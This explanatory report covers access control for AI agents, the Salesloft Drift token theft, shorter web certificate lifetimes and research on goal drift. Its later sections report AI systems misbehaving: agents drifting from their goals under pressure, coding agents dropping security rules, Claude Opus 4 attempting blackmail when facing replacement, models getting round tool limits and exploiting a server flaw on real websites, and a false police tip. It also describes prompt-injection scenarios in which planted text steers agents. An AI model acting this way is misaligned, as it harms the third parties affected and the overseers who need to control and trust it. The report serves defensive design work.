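The rules against combining certain permissions are one reason to decide access at the moment of use. These rules changed nothing when the language model worked, because it had already removed the dangerous pairs. Without the model, Noyan found that the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk in three departments but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The department lists contained both permissions in a forbidden pair, so the rules removed one even when a task needed that one and not the other. He proposes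 blocking an agent only if it has used one permission in a pair and then tries to use the other, but he hasn't tested this.

None of the 600 tasks was written to deceive the model, and Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who could alter a task's description could get the model to grant too much access. Some permissions were also too broad for any model to grant without unnecessary risk. Permission to read the database accounted for about a third of the remaining unnecessary risk, because it covered both harmless and confidential records. The invoice agent's permission to pay suppliers is also too broad, since a task that says "pay the electricity bill" requires only permission to pay one company one amount.

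### Putting a price on extra access

Agents also use more privilege than they need when they have the choice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study in which Yang and colleagues gave 11 agents a choice of tools in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool than the task required in over 30% of cases.

Part of the problem is that an agent usually can't see how much authority each option involves. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent connected to GitHub, where developers store and share code in repositories. One common type of token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in a single repository.

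They propose to charge for extra access by the minute, from a budget that refills over time. The agent would see the price before choosing a tool, and could save budget by handing access back early. The price is

cost per minute = s × (sum of h × w over all the extra permissions it holds)

The weight w increases with the power of the access requested. In the paper's example, it is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier s depends on how many of three risky properties the agent has combined so far in the session: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to change things or send information out. It is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The system refuses any request that would give the agent all three, whatever the budget. The factor h starts at 1 and increases with each recent request, by 0.25 for one made a moment ago and 0.125 for one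 made 30 minutes ago.

In one worked example, an agent repairs a program. It reads the code for six minutes, requests write access, makes the repair in another six minutes and then gives up both read and write access, at a cost of 93 units. Requesting both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have cost 240 units.

In the next task, an attacker has hidden an instruction in a public comment, and the agent begins to request access to its user's private repositories, one a minute. After eight requests, the price has risen from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3, and the agent doesn't have enough units for a ninth. The system then sends the owner a single message and adds the later requests to it, so he sees that an agent meant to be summarising comments is asking for 22 private repositories. If he had received 22 separate prompts, he might well have approved them one by one.

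These numbers come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would respond to the prices, and an agent has no natural reason to save its budget. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop legitimate work. The budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but a secret can leak in seconds. If an action could cause irreversible harm, Parkinson and colleagues would still forbid it or require approval for each use.

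### What the approver needs to see

A human administrator who gives a false reason for requesting access risks her job. An agent's reason comes from the same model that chose the action, so if a hidden instruction has misled the model, the reason will probably be misleading too. An honest but mistaken agent may be just as persuasive, because it would repeat its explanation whenever anyone asked.

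Parkinson and colleagues would build the explanation from facts that the system granting access already holds, such as the task, the permissions requested and what else the agent has had access to. Anthropic took a similar approach with the software that now approves actions in Claude Code, which removes the agent's messages so that they can't influence its decisions. In Anthropic's tests, the software was worse at stopping actions that went beyond the user's wishes when it could also read those messages and the results of earlier actions. People may be swayed in the same way, but the tests didn't include them. The invoice agent's request could show the original invoice, the supplier's bank account and the date that account last changed, all taken directly from the company's records.

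Delay is a bigger problem for some work than for other work. A coding agent that reaches an approval prompt at midnight may do nothing until morning, which helps explain why developers turn prompts off. Suppliers usually allow several weeks for payment, so the invoice agent could submit its payments in the morning and the head of accounts could approve them after lunch without causing any problems. She would also see them together, which would make a duplicate or an unfamiliar name easier to notice. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers so that one person's absence doesn't stop the work.

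Separate approvals are weakest against a series of actions that are each harmless alone, such as the invoice agent's split payments. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and argue that systems should authorise every use of a tool at the moment it happens. But they name the lack of limits on the combined effect of many uses as one of the two main remaining gaps.

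Even if each request listed the agent's recent payments to that supplier, the approver would have to notice the pattern, perhaps at the end of a long list. The payment system could instead apply the limit to each supplier's weekly total and ask for approval only when a payment would push the total over the limit. The second half of a split invoice would then need her approval, while most small payments would go through without a prompt. An agent that invented several suppliers could still stay under the limit for each, so adding a new supplier should require approval too.

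## Short-lived credentials: stolen agent tokens and the shrinking life of web certificates

Unlike just-in-time elevation, a short-lived credential needs no approver, because it expires unless the agent's software renews it. That makes it an easy way to protect against theft, but how well it works depends on how the credential is renewed and what the thief copied.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

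Suppose the invoice agent emails suppliers through an outside mail service. Many such connections use OAuth, a standard that lets software act for someone without knowing their password. It works roughly like this:

1. The finance manager logs in to the mail service and agrees that the agent may read and send messages from the accounts mailbox.
2. The mail service issues two tokens to the agent's software. The access token opens the mailbox and might last an hour. The refresh token can't open the mailbox, but the software can exchange it for a new access token. It might last for months or have no expiry date at all.
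3. The software sends the access token with every request to read or send mail.
4. When the access token is about to expire, the software presents the refresh token and receives a new access token. Many services also require a client secret, which is a kind of password for the application itself.
5. To end the arrangement early, someone revokes the refresh token, and the mail service stops issuing new access tokens.

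Revoking an access token may not disable it immediately. Some services design tokens that a server can verify by their signature alone, without checking whether they have been revoked. These tokens work until they expire, which is one reason to give them short lifetimes.

A thief who copies only the access token can use it for an hour at most, and for half an hour on average if he copies it at a random moment. If he also gets the refresh token, and the client secret where the service requires one, he can keep renewing his access until someone notices. Some services reduce this risk by replacing the refresh token at every use. If someone then uses an old one, two parties probably hold copies, and the service can cancel the whole connection.

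The finance manager makes a decision only in step 1, even if the agent then renews a one-hour token almost 44,000 times over five years. The server that renews the token couldn't judge whether the agent should still be emailing suppliers. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an ordinary OAuth permission to send email doesn't record the task, the recipient or the person who asked for it.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

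Drift is an AI chat agent that answers visitors on companies' websites. Salesloft, the software company that owns it, stored OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy those records. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

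The dates below come from Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and from statements in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* that summarise an investigation by Mandiant, Google's security firm.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion begins |
| March to June | Attackers download code from Salesloft's GitHub account and add a guest user |
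| Not stated | They enter Drift's cloud systems and take customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8–18 August | They use the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | They use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google warns that customers should treat every token connected to Drift as compromised |
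| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, and Mandiant's timeline ends |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

Early in September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed timeline of the breach of its Salesforce system. The attackers first logged in late on 12 August with a stolen credential. Over the next few days they counted records, studied how the support team worked and looked up how much data they could request at once. On 17 August they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August.

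Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

### What another schedule would have changed

In a quarterly access review, each customer would have checked whether Drift still needed its connection to Salesforce. For most customers it presumably did, because they were still using the chat agent. A quarterly review also had only a 5% chance of falling in the four and a half days between the first login at Cloudflare and the export.

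Reviewing whether the connection was still needed would have protected companies that had stopped using it. Sophos (2025), a security company, reported that its Secureworks business had shut down Drift and all its integrations in April, four months before the thefts. Sophos itself still used Drift but had set it up without a direct connection to Salesforce. A company could make either decision without suspecting that Drift was insecure.

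Salesloft might have gained more from a review than its customers would have. The attackers added their guest user to its GitHub account between March and June. Even if they added it on 30 June, a quarterly review of the account's users would have had about a 43% chance of happening before 8 August, and a reviewer could have asked who the guest was. During the clean-up, Salesloft stopped giving outside collaborators access to its GitHub account.

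Just-in-time access would have helped only if Salesforce had tied each request to a task. Software would have had to approve Drift's requests, because website visitors couldn't wait for a person to do it, and a thief with Drift's credentials could have made the same requests. But a chat agent helping one visitor shouldn't need every support case the company has handled. Limiting each request to one customer's records would have blocked the bulk export, though attackers could still have invented conversations to collect records one by one.

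If the attackers had copied only access tokens, a one-hour expiry would probably have reduced the number of victims without preventing the attack. They spent days exploring Cloudflare's system, and on 14 August they were still sending queries more than 15 hours after their last recorded login. With one-hour tokens, they would have had to work much faster or go back for new ones. But the export itself took less than four minutes, and the names of the programs they used suggest that they had automated the work across many organisations.

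The attackers also stole refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News. They could have used these to get new access tokens until 20 August, so limiting each one to an hour would have made almost no difference. Requiring a client secret might have stopped them, but Mandiant found that they had also taken secrets stored in Salesloft's systems, possibly including that one.

After the attack, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets of all its third-party integrations every week. A weekly replacement would have had a 65% chance of falling between the first login and the export. If the attackers already held Cloudflare's token when the thefts began on 8 August, a replacement would certainly have come before the export. But Drift's systems would also have had to store the new secret, and attackers still inside them could have copied it. Salesloft had the same problem when it revoked the tokens on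 20 August and asked customers to reconnect, because Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs for another 16 days. Salesloft saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity at the time. It later replaced its client keys, which cancelled all the affected tokens again.

Checking where requests came from would probably have been the most effective measure for the effort required. Salesloft states that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of network addresses, while the attackers reached Cloudflare's data from rented servers elsewhere. If Salesforce had refused Drift's tokens from any other address, the attackers would have had to send their requests through Drift's own systems. They had access to those systems, so the check might not have stopped them, but copying the tokens would not have been enough.

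### Why website certificates now expire sooner

Websites face the same problem of stolen and outdated credentials on a much larger scale. When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the site's domain name. Before issuing the certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to publish a random code there. Anyone who obtains the matching private key can pose as the site until the certificate expires or browsers receive notice that the authority has revoked it.

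In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, voted to shorten the maximum life of these certificates. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 authorities voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the four browser makers that voted, all supported it. Zacharopoulos (2025) announced in *Results of Review Period* that the decision took effect on 16 May. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025).

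One of the Forum's main reasons was that revocation doesn't work well for websites. Salesforce could cancel Drift's tokens centrally because it both issues and checks them. A certificate authority has to let browsers all over the world know that a certificate has been revoked. If a browser checks each certificate with the authority, the response may be slow or never arrive, and the authority learns which sites people visit. An attacker who controls the victim's network connection can also block the response. Helme (2020), a security researcher, called revocation "totally broken" as a defence against such an attacker.

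Revocation can also be too disruptive to use. In February 2020, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, found a bug in how it rechecked whether domain owners allowed it to issue certificates for them. The bug potentially affected about 3 million certificates, or 2.6% of its active ones, according to the incident record in Mozilla's *Let's Encrypt*. The rules gave Let's Encrypt until 5 March to revoke them. It announced in *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) that it would meet the deadline for 1,706,505 certificates it was confident site owners had already replaced, and for 445 high-priority ones. It left the others valid past the deadline to avoid breaking so many websites, and noted that they would expire fairly soon anyway because its certificates last at most 90 days.

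Often nobody asks for revocation. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) examines companies that move their website from one hosting provider to another. The former provider may keep a valid certificate and its private key until the certificate expires, although it no longer needs them. An attacker who breaks into the former provider can then pose as the website without triggering a browser warning. The leftover certificate is much like the invoice agent's access to the sold subsidiary's folder, except that the certificate has an end date.

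Let's Encrypt has gone further than the Forum requires by offering certificates that last 160 hours, or just under a week. Aas (2025) explained in *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025* that these certificates would not include the addresses browsers use to check for revocation. McPherrin (2026) reported in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that they became generally available in January 2026, but site owners have to ask for them and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default. It requires the six-day limit only for certificates issued for a numerical internet address instead of a domain name, because those addresses change hands more often. In the formula for the best review interval, this means a higher r and therefore a shorter T.

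### Objections to 47 days

Wilson (2025) put the proposal to the Forum on behalf of Apple in *Discussion Period Begins*. The most detailed objections came from HARICA, a Greek certificate authority that was willing to go down to 100 days but not 47. HARICA expected to issue about eight times as many certificates, and doubted that the public logs that record every certificate could handle the increase. It also reported that some customers, including government agencies, had old systems that couldn't renew certificates automatically, so they would have to pay for new software or hire people to replace certificates by hand.

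HARICA also asked what share of domain names change owners each year. If that share was very small, HARICA argued, the extra security wouldn't justify the burden, just as nobody makes citizens renew their passports every year in case they have changed their names. Wilson replied that a certificate should reflect who controls a domain now, however rarely domains change hands.

HARICA was right to ask for this figure, which is part of r. But the best interval also depends on c, the cost of each check, which automation reduces to almost nothing. A website that renews automatically can therefore justify frequent renewal even if its domain is very unlikely to change owners. For an organisation that still renews by hand, c is much higher and HARICA's objection is stronger. If the same formula applies and the best certificate lifetime is between 47 and 100 days, choosing the wrong end of that range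 would raise costs by no more than about 30%. The cost of moving from manual to automatic renewal probably matters more than the exact limit.

Another participant, Wendy Brown, who supports a US government agency, said that many organisations avoid changing their systems at certain times, such as the end of the year, and that 90-day certificates make it easier to fit renewals around these freezes. Aaron Gable, an engineer at Let's Encrypt, was unconvinced because software already refreshes its tokens and restarts parts of itself during a freeze. When Brown asked what 45-day certificates would add to security for a site whose owner hadn't changed, Rich Salz replied that they would halve the exposure if something went wrong. He added that, by her reasoning, one could also ask what was wrong with 450 days.

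Renewal can cause outages. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* warns that software set to renew every 60 days will fail once certificates last only 45. It recommends renewing about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime, which leaves the last third for fixing problems. Shorter certificate lifetimes therefore make websites, and agents, more dependent on the issuer.

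| Life of the credential | Renewal after | Time left if renewal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| 45 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| 160 hours | 107 hours | 53 hours |
| 1 hour | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |

Helme reported that Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for 2 hours and 12 minutes while it fixed the 2020 bug. Websites with 90-day certificates had weeks to spare, and even six-day certificates would have left enough time. The same interruption at a server that issues one-hour tokens would lock out every agent that relies on it. A company could run a second issuing server, but it would then have to protect both from thieves.

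Despite its objections, HARICA voted for the final version. The Forum phased in the changes over several years so that it could alter the later steps if problems appeared. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says that the organisation chose a 90-day certificate lifetime when it launched in 2015 partly so that people could still renew by hand, and that it is more comfortable with shorter lifetimes now that automation is common.

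### The Forum's two clocks

The Forum set separate limits for how long a certificate lasts and for how long a certificate authority may rely on a check of who controls the domain. Without the second limit, a site could receive a new certificate every week based on a check from years ago. The April 2025 decision will reduce the maximum age of a domain check from 398 days to 10 by March 2029, a much larger cut than the one to certificate lifetimes.

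HARICA wanted to keep the two limits equal, as they had been in the past. Gable replied that equal limits mislead people about how long a break-in can matter. Suppose an attacker controls a domain for one afternoon and passes the authority's check. On the last day that the check remains valid, he can use it to obtain a new certificate, which then lasts for its full life. The attacker can therefore pose as the site for as long as the two limits added together:

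longest time an old check can have effect = reuse limit + life of the certificate

| Rule | Life of certificate | Reuse limit for domain check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, before March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| Forum, from March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |
| Let's Encrypt's default, until February 2027 | 90 days | 30 days | 120 days |
| Let's Encrypt's default, from February 2027 | 64 days | 10 days | 74 days |
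| Let's Encrypt's default, from February 2028 | 45 days | 7 hours | About 45 days |

If the Forum had cut certificate lifetimes to 47 days but left the reuse limit at 398 days, a check could still have had effect for 445 days. Most of the improvement comes from requiring fresh evidence.

Old evidence also complicates an issuer's work. Let's Encrypt has to check whether a domain's owner allows it to issue certificates, and repeat the check if the result is more than a few hours old. The 2020 bug was in the software for these repeat checks. Let's Encrypt said the seven-hour limit it proposed would let it remove that software, though some site owners would have to prove control more often.

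Frequent proof could become a formality, though. Let's Encrypt is helping to develop a method in which the site owner publishes a permanent record in the domain's settings, and the certificate authority looks for that record at each renewal. This should work well when a domain is sold, because the buyer will normally replace the settings. It won't help if the owner has forgotten about the record, because each new check will still rely on a decision that may be years old.

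The Forum also sets a longer limit for reusing information other than control of the domain, such as the name of the company behind a website. This limit eventually falls from 825 days to 398. A 47-day certificate can therefore contain a company name that nobody has checked for over a year. In July 2026, a ballot from the CA/Browser Forum (2026) made the domain checks for Extended Validation certificates, which also confirm the company's identity, follow the same limits as those for other certificates.

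None of these checks covers whether the holder is fit to have a certificate. A fraudster who registers a domain that resembles a bank's can prove each time that he controls it, so the authority will keep renewing his certificate.

### What a renewal would have to check

An agent can hold a short-lived credential even when the evidence for trusting the agent is old. Suppose the company tested the invoice agent in January, and its one-hour token has renewed automatically ever since. In September, the token is less than an hour old, but the evidence that the agent can be trusted to pay suppliers is eight months old.

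For a renewal to count as re-justification, the issuing server would have to check the agent's identity, need and fitness, with a maximum age for each kind of evidence. For the right to pay suppliers, the rules might look like this:

| Check | Evidence | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A signature from a private key that cannot leave the agent's machine, sent from an expected network address | Fresh at every renewal |
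| Need | The head of accounts confirms that the agent still pays suppliers, and for which parts of the company | 90 days |
| Fitness | Results on old invoices with known correct entries, and the share of recent payments that staff had to correct | 30 days |

The ages are only examples. A company could use the formula for the cheapest review interval to set the limits for need and fitness, and base the token's life on how fast a likely theft would be. The results can differ greatly. On the illustrative figures for the payment right, a perfect review would be worth doing every 26 days, while the attackers at Cloudflare needed less than four minutes for their final export.

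A token should expire no later than the evidence behind it. If the agent's fitness results expire at noon and it asks for a one-hour token at 11:40, it should get one that lasts 20 minutes. This would avoid the problem that Gable described, because the life of the token would no longer add to the age of the evidence. Checking three dates takes a server almost no time, so the company could renew tokens every few minutes without adding work for people.

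The agent shouldn't be able to supply the evidence of its own need or fitness, because a thief or a faulty agent could submit an old result with a new date. The head of accounts would record her decision in one system, the test results would come from another, and the issuing server would read both directly. Somebody could still write a script that confirms the agent's need every 90 days, which would turn the decision into a permanent record like the one Let's Encrypt plans to accept. Asking which suppliers the agent paid last month, and why, would be more informative, and a script would have more trouble answering.

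Expiry also has to end any connection the agent has already opened. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) found that browsers could resume an earlier session with a website without checking whether the site's certificate had since expired, so a dishonest server could keep a session going long after a short-lived certificate had run out. Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to limit how long sessions last. If the invoice agent opened a connection to the payment system at 9 am with a one-hour token, the payment system should close that connection at 10 am unless the agent presents a new token.

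When the evidence of an agent's fitness expires, the agent need not lose all its access. Surapani and colleagues recommend separating the identity that software uses to log in from its authority to take a particular action. A server would grant that authority only after considering the user, the policy and the request. An invoice agent whose fitness results had expired could then still log in and read current invoices, but it couldn't pay them.

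The company could also borrow the two-thirds rule from certificates. If fitness results are valid for 30 days, it would repeat the test on day 20, leaving ten days to repair a broken test or find a substitute for an absent reviewer before supplier payments stop. A new model or tool could make the results out of date well before the 30 days are up, so the time limit can only be a maximum.

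## Whether and how fast agents' competence and goals change

A company that treats fitness results as valid for 30 days assumes that its agent won't change much in that time. Continuous vetting of people with security clearances gives a rough yearly figure for how often new problems appear, but researchers haven't established such a figure for AI agents. Their experiments measure how behaviour changes during one long job or from one model to the next, and an agent could finish a long job and be moved to a new model on the same day.

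### Four sources of change

The model inside an agent is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. The agent's actions also depend on its context, which is all the text the model reads before it chooses the next action. The context begins with standing instructions, called the system prompt, and grows as the software adds each action and its result. A run lasts from when the agent starts with a fresh context until the software discards that context. Some agents also have a memory: notes that the software saves and adds to the context of later runs.

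| What changes | When it changes | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model | When the vendor or the company switches versions | The new version enters credit notes as bills |
| The instructions, tools or memory | When someone edits them, or the agent saves a note | A manager adds an order to cut late payments |
| The context during a long run | As the agent reads and writes more text | The agent repeats a mistake it made 100 invoices earlier |
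| The surroundings | When something happens outside the agent | A supplier starts to send invoices in another currency |

None of these changes happens on a fixed schedule. If a company keeps the same model and instructions, saves no memory and starts a new run for each invoice, the agent itself might stay the same for a year. The company can record changes to the model or instructions on the day it makes them, and its software can count how much text a run has produced. Changes in the agent's surroundings are harder to notice, because whoever changes the invoice format may not know that an agent reads it.

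### A trading goal under pressure

Most later work builds on an experiment by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. They put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. No stock served both goals. Each step represented one quarter of trading, in which the agent received prices and could buy or sell.

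The agents also received messages that pushed them towards the other goal. An agent told to reduce emissions might read that competitors were earning more, or get an email from a pension fund that needed better returns. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal. Once an agent strayed, it began to see news articles that praised its new strategy.

The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such messages:

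drift score = share of money put into the right stocks in the baseline run − share put into them under pressure

An agent that invested 80% of its money correctly in the baseline run and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

All four models drifted over 30 steps when their instructions only stated the goal. Their scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Some of this may have been a reasonable reading of vague instructions, since a human fund manager would also take notice if investors complained. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only" goal and that it should ignore the other.

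In a harder test, agents had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to their real goal of reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still returned to its goal after 64 steps, and its drift score for new investments never rose above zero in 240 runs. In the hardest conditions, it sometimes failed to sell all the old stocks. The other models were also worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones, so a tester who looked only at new purchases would have missed much of the drift.

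The 64 steps represented 16 years of trading but amounted to just over 90,000 tokens. These tokens are the pieces in which a model reads and writes text, each about three-quarters of an English word, and are unrelated to access tokens. If the invoice agent used 2,000 tokens per invoice and handled 200 invoices a day in one run, it would reach that total after about 45 invoices, less than a quarter of a day's work.

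Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most agents drifted much less, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the drift. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past responses with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense examples. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behavior, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

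Arike and colleagues doubt that real agents will face such stark choices or such persistent pressure. But an invoice agent might come fairly close, because suppliers who want their money write often, and many have a good reason to ask for an exception. The researchers found that messages pressuring an agent worked best when they appealed to its training to be helpful, harmless and honest.

Asking the agent to state its goal was a simple check for drift that worked well in this experiment. The researchers asked at the end of each run, and the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal. A company could ask its invoice agent the same question every hour. The answers would help detect unintended drift, but not if the agent had a reason to hide its goal.

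### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted again. The researchers used more explicit instructions and a different score, so better models may not fully explain the improvement over the 2025 results.

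They then gave the newer models a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, and let them continue for ten more steps. The results varied much more.

| Model | What it did after taking over |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Returned to the profit goal consistently |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but did not fully return to it |
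| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | Adopted the drift and generally made it worse |

"With reasoning" means that the model writes out its thinking before it acts. In a longer version of the test, where the transcript contained a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money in the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

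A new model could therefore continue an old model's mistakes. If a company replaced the invoice agent's model because it had been splitting payments, but let the new model continue from the old transcript, the new model might split payments too. The researchers chose a transcript with clear drift, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in practice.

Agents may also fail to follow new instructions. In another test, an agent pursued profits for 15 steps before researchers rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits, although Claude usually switched when reasoning was on. If the head of accounts changed the invoice agent's instructions at noon, starting a new run would be safer than continuing the morning's run.

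Drift also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which agents had the goal of putting insured patients first in an emergency room but faced pressure to put the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from a drifting agent that had faced the same pressure. The researchers think the simpler sorting task may have made it easier to recover. Many people would also prefer an agent that drifted toward putting the sickest first, so whether a low drift score is desirable depends on the agent's original goal.

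### Rules that fail after a few tasks

Coding agents can abandon a rule within a dozen tasks. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in random order and one rule to follow throughout. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a demand from outside auditors. They ran each version ten times per model.

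In one version, the agent worked on a payment service and had to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it. Comments argued that skipping the check was insecure. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini broke this rule in every run. The rate of violations the agent had explicitly planned rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth task. A company that tested the agent on its first task and found it obedient would have learned little about its behavior on the ninth.

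GPT-5 mini was also one of the two steadiest models in the trading experiment, where it held its goal for 30 steps. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, drifted little on the payment service but did drift in other versions, where the comments appealed to privacy or warned against storing passwords in the code. A company therefore can't use a good result in one setting to predict how long the same model would follow a different rule.

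The agents mostly broke rules that made the software less secure or private, and rarely broke rules that protected it. Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by inventing a security concern. For example, a thief might email the invoice agent that a supplier's bank account had been hacked and that it should pay a new one. The agents sometimes removed protections too. Grok Code Fast 1, the third model, stopped anonymising personal records when comments argued that the full data was more useful.

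GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 neglected a rule about passwords more often in later tasks, even without the pressure of comments opposing it. The second count showed no sign that they had planned this, so the researchers suspect that the models became worse at following the rule, which would be a loss of competence within a run.

### New versions and growing memory

Agents' competence is generally rising fast from version to version. Menon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues, which found that the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year.

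An upgrade can improve an agent overall and still make it unfit for a particular grant of authority. Suppose the old version of the invoice agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 invoices, but none on the 30 credit notes among them. On the same invoices, the new version makes 15 errors, ten of them on credit notes. The error rate has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, but the agent now mishandles a third of the credit notes. A company that looked only at the overall error rate would approve the upgrade.

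How often a model misbehaves can change just as abruptly between versions. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of test scenarios in 2025, typically when it faced replacement or a conflict between goals. Anthropic's models from Haiku 4.5 onwards scored perfectly on the same kind of test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's published test results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Those tests were designed to provoke such actions, so the rates in ordinary work should be much lower.

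These are improvements, but they mean test results for one version are little help in predicting how the next will behave. Perfect scores can be misleading too. Haiku 4.5 also broke rules in the coding experiment and later sent a false tip to the police.

Long deployments are harder to study than single runs. Menon and colleagues point to Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by Backlund and Petersson in which agents run a vending machine business. Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over deployments of more than 20 million tokens. At 2,000 tokens per invoice, the invoice agent would use 20 million tokens on 10,000 invoices, or about ten weeks' work. The Vending-Bench simulations are much closer to the length of a real deployment than the trading experiments are, but the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

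None of the 2025 and 2026 drift experiments gave an agent a memory that built up over months. The inherited transcripts are the nearest equivalent, since a saved note, like a transcript, can carry a mistake into a run that would otherwise have started fresh. For example, the invoice agent might save a note that a supplier "prefers two smaller payments" and follow it for a year. Notes are much shorter than transcripts, so they may influence the agent less, but they last longer, and it's possible that nobody will read them.

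### Unintended actions on real websites

Evidence from outside simulations is less orderly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

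Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. In a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model wrote that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. The website contained no description of the killer.

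The fault was in the instructions before the run began. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model behaved better in June and then got worse. A careful reader of the instructions might have noticed the gap before the first run, but a later review would have had no change to detect.

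The police website marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it, which they put at two months, "unacceptable". Anthropic had started reviewing test transcripts in July, but it began with cybersecurity tests and widened the search later, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026). The time to discovery therefore depended mainly on when someone searched the right records.

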